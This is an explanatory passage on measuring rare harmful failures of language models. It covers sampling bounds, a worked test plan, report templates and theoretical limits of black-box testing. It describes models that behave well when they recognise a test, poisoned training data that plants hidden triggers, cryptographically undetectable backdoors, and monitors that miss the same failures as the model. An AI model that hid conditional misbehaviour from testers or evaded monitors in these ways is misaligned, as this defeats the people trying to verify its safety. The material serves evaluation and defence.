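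Successive versions of a benchmark can be just as hard to compare. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 19.8 percentage points in the previous full release of the MLCommons benchmark and by 7.6 points in the new one. Maple and colleagues caution that the smaller increase is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried 36 versions of one attack on a small open model. The best version succeeded on 81% of prompts and the average version on 16%, but every prompt was vulnerable to at least one version. They recommend reporting all three figures, since a developer who knows only the best version's rate would underestimate how many prompts are vulnerable.

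### Spending a million responses

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its assistant, the first that can make payments. It has the budget to generate and judge a million responses. The judge catches 90% of failures, and people read every response it flags in the representative sample and the strata. The table shows one possible plan, with invented results.

| Part of the test | Model tested | Responses | Failures |
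|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | New version | 600,000 | 0 |
| Strata from suspect regions | New version | 200,000 | 12 |
| Search, five campaigns | New version | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| Search, three control campaigns | Version known to be unsafe | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Search, fresh messages | New version | 20,000 | 240 |
| Tail estimates | Altered, less safe version | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| Tail estimates, direct check | New version | 20,000 | 4 |

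The search should come first. If it leads the company to change the model, the other parts have to test the changed version.

For the representative sample, the company draws 600,000 messages from conversations with the old version and takes one response to each. With no confirmed failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(0.9 × 600,000), or one in 180,000. Dividing by 0.9 allows for failures that the judge misses. The bound applies only to conversations like the old ones, which include no payments because the old version couldn't make any.

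**Strata.** The company chooses 20 kinds of prompt that training may not have covered well, such as payments and long conversations in less common languages, and tests 10,000 prompts of each. If a stratum has no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 3,000. To be 95% confident that 20 such bounds all hold, the company would have to loosen each to about one in 1,500. All 12 failures involve payments, which puts the failure rate for payments at about 0.13%, with an upper bound of 0.22%. The company can't calculate an overall failure rate from the strata unless it knows how common each kind of prompt will be.

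The automated search proves that certain failures exist. The company then tests 2,000 fresh messages from each of the ten worst categories the search found, to estimate how often the model fails in each. The 8% success rate of the five campaigns measures only how well the search worked. If the campaigns had found nothing, the company would need the control campaigns to interpret that result. Even if all three controls succeeded, the search might detect as few as 37% of models with the same fault.

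For 80 especially serious requests, the company draws 1,000 responses to each from a less safe version of the model and reweights them. This can estimate elicitation probabilities of around one in 10,000 for those requests, but it can't rule out kinds of failure that the less safe version rarely produces, and it provides no evidence about other requests.

False alarms are especially damaging here. A real failure might have a weight of 0.0005, while an ordinary safe response has a weight of about 1. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response among the 1,000 sampled for a request, the error adds about 0.001 to the estimate, which is ten times as large as a true elicitation probability of one in 10,000. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about one such error per request, so people have to read every flagged response with a large weight. When their measurements change unexpectedly,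 Dobi and colleagues similarly have experts check the flagged items that most affect the estimate.

To check the estimates directly, the company samples 2,000 ordinary responses to each of the ten requests with the highest estimates. If those estimates average one in 5,000, the company should see about four failures. If it saw 40, the estimates from the altered model would have left out something important.

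Adding up the whole table gives 26,256 failures in a million responses, or 2.6%, but 22,000 of those failures came from versions that no customer will use, so the total isn't a useful failure rate. Pooling only the representative sample and the strata gives 12 failures in 800,000, or 15 in a million. That overstates the overall rate if payments make up 0.1% of real use, because the observed payment failures would then add only about 1.2 in a million. Pooling the strata alone understates the rate for payments, since 12 failures in 200,000 is a twentieth of the rate observed there. To combine these results, the company has to weight each kind of prompt by its share of real use.

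### Writing the report

Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents for leading AI models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Her template includes both numbers and whether each trial is a prompt or a whole campaign. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering, adds the exact model version, the test date and the rule for when to stop sampling. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's version, instructions and cutoff.

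For the representative sample in the example, a report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, system prompt and safety filters; tested November 2–6 |
| Failures covered | A published list, with a definition of each |
| Prompt distribution | 600,000 messages drawn at random from October's conversations with the old version; no payments or attached files |
| Instructions to prompt writers | None, because users wrote the messages |
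| Sampling settings | Same temperature, length limit and tools as the product, except payments |
| Responses per prompt | One; sample size fixed in advance |
| Judge | Exact version, instructions and cutoff; caught 180 of 200 known failures |
| Human review | All 600 flagged responses; 3,000 unflagged responses, with no failures |
| Failures seen | 0 of 600,000 |
| 95% upper bound | One in 180,000, if the judge catches 90% of failures |
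| Out of date after | Any change to the model, system prompt, tools or filters; a marked change in users or their requests; a newly published attack |

The 3,000 unflagged responses alone would allow for about 600 missed failures. The upper bound is much lower, but it depends on the 200 known failures being typical of the ones the judge has to catch.

Changing the judge makes new results incomparable with old ones, even if the model being tested stays the same. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one judge's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. A company that upgrades its judge should rescore its stored responses with the new judge before comparing two versions of its assistant.

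With these results, the company could justifiably write: "We tested one response to each of 600,000 messages from October's conversations and found no confirmed failures of the listed kinds. If our judge catches 90% of such failures, we are 95% confident that fewer than one response in 180,000 fails in conversations like these. In a separate test of payments, about one response in 750 failed."

The statement "No harmful behaviour was found, so the model is safe" would not be justified. The first half is true only of the representative sample and leaves out the payment failures. Even if no part of the test had found a failure, the second half would treat an upper bound on the failure rate as zero and extend it to prompts that nobody tested.

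## What no practical sample can cover

A developer with a larger budget can test more prompts and lower the upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound still applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur shows how little we can conclude from it about other prompts. Suppose a model fails only on one group of prompts. If that group is almost absent from the test but makes up most of real use, the test will probably find no failures, and the model will fail most of its users.

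### A condition that tests rarely meet

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, formalises this worry as theorems. A black-box tester sends prompts and reads responses but can't look inside the model. In the paper's setup, the model contains a hidden switch that is on for some prompts and off for the rest. When the switch is off, an unsafe model responds exactly as a safe one would. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include little snow but whose buyer drives in snow on nearly every trip.

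| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | Number of prompts the tester tries |
| ε | Largest share of test prompts that turn the switch on |
| δ | Smallest share of prompts in real use that turn it on |
| ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | Average harm per response with the switch off and on, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| L | The difference between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ |

The tester wants to know the average harm in real use. If a failure counts as 1 and anything else as 0, this average is the failure rate.

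A passive tester draws the m prompts at random from the test population. With a probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, none of them turns the switch on, and the results then look the same for a safe and an unsafe model. But the harm the two models do in real use differs by at least δL, so no estimate can be close to the truth for both. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of them, the average error of any estimate is at least

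(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose one in a million test prompts and 1% of prompts in real use turn the switch on, and the model fails exactly when the switch is on. If the true failure rate is either zero or 1%, the bound after 100,000 test prompts is 0.0025 × 0.905, or about 0.23 percentage points. As in the zero-failure calculation, three million test prompts would have a 95% chance of turning the switch on at least once. The theorem also shows that a test that never turns the switch on puts no limit on δ.

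An adaptive tester chooses each prompt after reading the earlier responses. To make this useless, Srivastava scatters the condition with a hash function, a rule that assigns every prompt a number that looks random. The switch is on if the number is below ε. Earlier responses then give no clue about where to look next, so m prompts have at most an mε chance of turning the switch on. For the worst model of this kind, the average error is at least

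(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is much weaker than the passive one because it has ε in place of δ. In the same example, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A tester who found nothing and reported a failure rate of zero would typically be wrong by only about one in a million. A condition scattered evenly over all prompts is, on average, as rare in real use as in the test. It can be rare in the test and common in real use only if real use is concentrated on prompts where the condition holds.

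Srivastava's third theorem shows how someone with a secret key could deliberately make a condition hold in real use while testers almost never trigger it. It relies on a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without the key. Each prompt contains a message and a code, and the condition holds when applying the function to the code gives the message. Someone with the key can work out a matching code for any message, so the condition can hold in all of real use (δ = 1). A tester without the key can only guess. If messages and codes are 128 bits long, each random guess succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The theorem covers any such tester with realistic computing power, however cleverly they choose their prompts.

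The argument holds only if the tester can't compute the function. Otherwise, the tester could pick any code, compute the message that matches it, and turn the switch on at the first attempt. The proof also doesn't account for pairs that match under every key. In RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, the code 1 always matches the message 1, so a designer would have to exclude such pairs. Like most of cryptography, the theorem rests on the unproven assumption that suitable functions exist.

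In practice, an ordinary password would defeat a black-box tester just as well. There are about 10³¹ strings of 20 letters and digits, so a tester who had tried a billion a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about one in 30,000.

### The engineers' argument from time

Engineers reached a similar conclusion about software without assuming any hidden condition. Civil aircraft have long had to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this limit is not unreasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

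In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for something similar. If a program has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in ten billion hours. An engineer who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six programs and found that the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

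Littlewood and Strigini put the same point as a forecast. If a tester knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand and sees no failures in a period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A clean test therefore gives only a 50% chance that an equally long period of use will also be clean. A million clean responses to real prompts would give a 50% chance that the next million are clean, but only a 0.04% chance of no failures in a day of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages. A tester with good reason to expect a very low failure rate would be more optimistic, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier reasons and little from the test.

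Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for programs that act rarely but run quickly. A program that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could pass the same test in about 16 days. Language models don't fit this exception well. A developer can run many copies at once, but each test response takes about as much computation as a response to a user. To show with 95% confidence that a deployment of N responses will have less than one failure on average, the developer needs about 3N test responses without a failure. For a year of ChatGPT traffic, that is 2.7 trillion responses, which would cost roughly three times as much as serving the users.

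This limit shifts as computing gets cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted after two decades that engineers could now simulate far longer tests, and that doubts about whether the test set-up and the judge could be trusted had become more important. They also say that no fixed number marks the limit for all systems, because the limit depends on the system and the other evidence about it. Even with cheaper computing, a tester could not practically guess a 128-bit code.

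### Hidden conditions that come from training

Srivastava designed the models in the theorems to be as hard to test as possible, but training can also produce hidden conditions. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned training examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden trigger once someone adds clean, contrasting examples. Their explanation is that the clean examples show the model where the behaviour doesn't belong, so it learns to associate the behaviour with the trigger.

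In one experiment, a small open model trained only on the poisoned examples gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present, not far above its rate of 4.3% before training. When clean examples were mixed in, the rate rose to 15.7% with the trigger but was 4.5% under an ordinary prompt. A developer who tests each batch of training data separately could therefore pass a batch that becomes harmful when combined with another. The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and Clarke and colleagues have not tested the effect in a model's initial training.

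Hidden conditions can also arise without an attacker. Researchers already knew that a model trained to write insecure code may start to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing ordinary, helpful conversations into the training data can leave this misbehaviour in place under particular conditions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. But when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for the one trained on 90%. The request was harmless but resembled the code in the training data. Adding ordinary conversations in a second round of training left a similar hidden condition.

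### People who search and models that recognise tests

Two people can run the same program and see very different numbers of failures, so Zhao warns that claims about reliability don't replace separate arguments about security. Someone who wants a harmful response won't send the same prompts as ordinary users.

Suppose prompts vary in ten features, such as tone and format, each with four options, and a model fails only when all ten are set the right way. A random prompt has about a one in a million chance of triggering the failure. But if each right setting noticeably weakens the model's refusals, an attacker can find the settings one feature at a time in at most 40 tries. Real feedback is noisier, so the search takes longer, but it can still be far faster than random sampling.

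Testers can use the same feedback, and they start earlier. But they have to find every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one. If a model has 100 separate weaknesses and a red team has a 95% chance of finding each, the team has a 0.6% chance of finding them all and misses five on average.

A model that recognises tests causes a different problem. Suppose 90% of unsafe models would recognise a test suite and behave well throughout it. An unsafe model then has at least a 90% chance of a clean result, so that result can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a tenth, however many prompts the suite has. Kaur gives the general form of this argument. If a model adopts a single policy when it infers that it is being tested, all its responses depend on that policy, and together they can reveal no more than the policy does.

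More prompts would help if the model judged separately whether each one was a test. If it failed to recognise one test prompt in ten, a sample ten times as large would offset the loss of the other nine-tenths. If it did not judge them separately, the tester would need prompts of another kind, such as the real conversations in OpenAI's deployment simulations.

### Are the worst cases typical?

Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden switches of this kind. The theorems also assume that a model gives no sign of its condition until the condition is met, but real models often do. In Clarke and colleagues' misalignment experiment, a system prompt that resembled the trigger produced misaligned responses 9.5% of the time, compared with 5% before training. A tester could notice that difference in a few hundred responses without knowing the trigger.

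The conditions that Dubiński and colleagues found are even easier to look for, because they resemble the training data. A developer knows what a model was trained on and can write test prompts that imitate the formats and subjects of that data. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested also suggest that, for many rare failures, similar prompts produce more common failures that a search can find.

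But a trigger can also be very specific. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model answered in German when the prompt contained one particular name, but not when it contained any of the other names they tried. They didn't try names that closely resembled it, so some of those might also have worked. In any case, an attacker can choose a trigger for which near misses give no useful clues, and a search that relies on such clues can't home in on it.

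According to Kaur's calculations, a skilled campaign that succeeds mainly against unsafe models can also provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts. It loses this advantage when harmful behaviour is triggered by a random string. The campaign would find harmful responses about equally often in otherwise identical models with and without the trigger, so finding none leaves the odds of a trigger about the same.

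### Looking inside the model

Srivastava's last theorem concerns a tester who can read the model's internal activity. The tester has a probe, a classifier that judges whether the switch is on for a given prompt. Its quality γ is the share of "on" cases it catches plus the share of "off" cases it correctly clears, minus one. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and guessing gives 0. To estimate the harm in real use to within ε_R, with a probability η of missing by more, the theorem requires

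18/(γ²ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

prompts from real use and the same number from the test population. The switch's rarity in tests, ε, has vanished from the formula. For a probe with a γ of 0.8, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the answer is about 1.5 million of each.

Most of the advantage comes not from the probe but from assuming that the tester has prompts from real use, which the passive tester lacked. With those prompts, a tester could estimate the failure rate just as precisely by judging the model's responses to about 18,000 of them, without examining its internals. The proof also overstates the probe's advantage because it treats every test prompt as informative about the harm done with the switch on, although test prompts almost never turn it on.

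The theorem also assumes that the hidden state is either on or off and that the tester has a working probe with known error rates. Building a probe normally requires examples of the condition, and a tester who had those would already know about the problem. A probe is more useful for warning of a known condition before the model acts, or when a response looks harmless and only the internal activity reveals the condition.

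Cryptographic techniques can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection, under certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* defines a backdoor as black-box undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the altered model from a normally trained one by sending it inputs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the procedure fails even with the model's complete architecture and weights. Researchers have built backdoors that meet this stricter definition if the cryptographic assumptions hold. Backdoors from ordinary poisoned data may be easier to detect, but a developer who receives a model from an untrusted source can't rely on inspection alone.

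Catching a trigger at the moment someone uses it may be easier, because the defender then has the suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a population of inputs and a function that answers yes or no to each.
2. The game picks a trigger at random from the population.
3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer to the trigger changes, while at most a share ε of all answers change.
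4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can learn from random inputs how the function normally behaves, predict its answer to the suspicious input, and check whether the actual answer agrees. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote removes most mistakes. The defence works reliably if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. This dimension is a measure of how flexible a class of functions is, defined as the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers.

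With realistic computing power, the defence still works for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues show that it fails for general circuits of moderate size if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, because the attacker can scramble the altered function so that its description doesn't help the defender. The defence also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender might have no way to tell which function was the original. A large language model is closer to a general circuit than to the simple functions that are easy to defend, though ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble a model.

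### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can also release a model to a few users, watch for failures, and expand slowly. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if there have been no failures so far, a stage that doubles the total number of responses has an even chance of bringing the first one. Going from a million clean responses to a billion takes about ten doublings, so the chance of getting there without a failure is about 0.1%. Staged release is therefore unlikely to prevent the first failure, but it can limit the number of failures if someone notices the first and stops the expansion. The developer can expect only about one failure in the next stage, instead of hundreds in a full release.

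Staged release is a good trade-off for a failure such as a false report that a task is finished, but a poor one for a failure that would be unacceptable even once. Early users may also differ from later ones, and someone who knows a trigger can wait until the release is complete. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could have looser requirements early in their use, as long as everyone treats this as a political decision about acceptable risk and not as a technical finding.

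A monitor that checks every response can stop harm even when no one predicted the prompt that would cause it. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to one prompt in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1% of known failures. If it misses the same share of failures in real use, a harmful response gets through on one prompt in a million. But the model and the monitor may fail on the same prompts. When separate teams wrote the same program, their versions often failed on the same difficult inputs. If the unusual requests that confuse the model also make the monitor miss half of the failures, a harmful response gets through on one prompt in 20,000. A monitor also can't prevent harm if it only reads the log after an agent has acted, for example by deleting files.

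The British nuclear industry worked around this problem by limiting its reliance on software. Under its guidelines in the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the safety had to come from separate mechanisms. The equivalent for a language model is to withhold powers that would make a rare failure catastrophic, such as the ability to move large sums without human approval, though this makes the agent less useful.

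A developer's track record also provides some evidence, but less than one might expect. If ten earlier models all met a target and the tester knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will. Even that figure assumes the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when it has new tools.

### Conclusions for each kind of rarity

Sampling works when the prompt is common and the bad response is rare, and a developer can then publish a defensible upper bound on the failure rate. The main limits are cost and the judge's errors. For failures too rare to measure this way, the most useful protection is a filter that checks each response before the user sees it, since the harm is usually visible in the response. The filter also has to withstand someone who sends the same request a million times.

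Some rare prompts produce the bad response every time. By testing a representative sample, a developer can put an upper bound on the combined share of such prompts in similar traffic, including those nobody has thought of. That bound doesn't apply to a new tool or to people who deliberately look for failures. In those cases, the developer can list the situations it tested but can't say what fraction of the dangerous ones they represent.

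No practical sample of prompts is enough to rule out a concealed trigger such as a random string. More useful evidence comes from checking who could alter the training data and the weights, examining the model's internals, and monitoring the model in use. A skilled attacker may defeat all of these checks, so a developer should state that its test results don't rule out planted triggers. A hidden condition that training created by accident should be easier to find, because its cues are likely to resemble the training data, which the developer can search.
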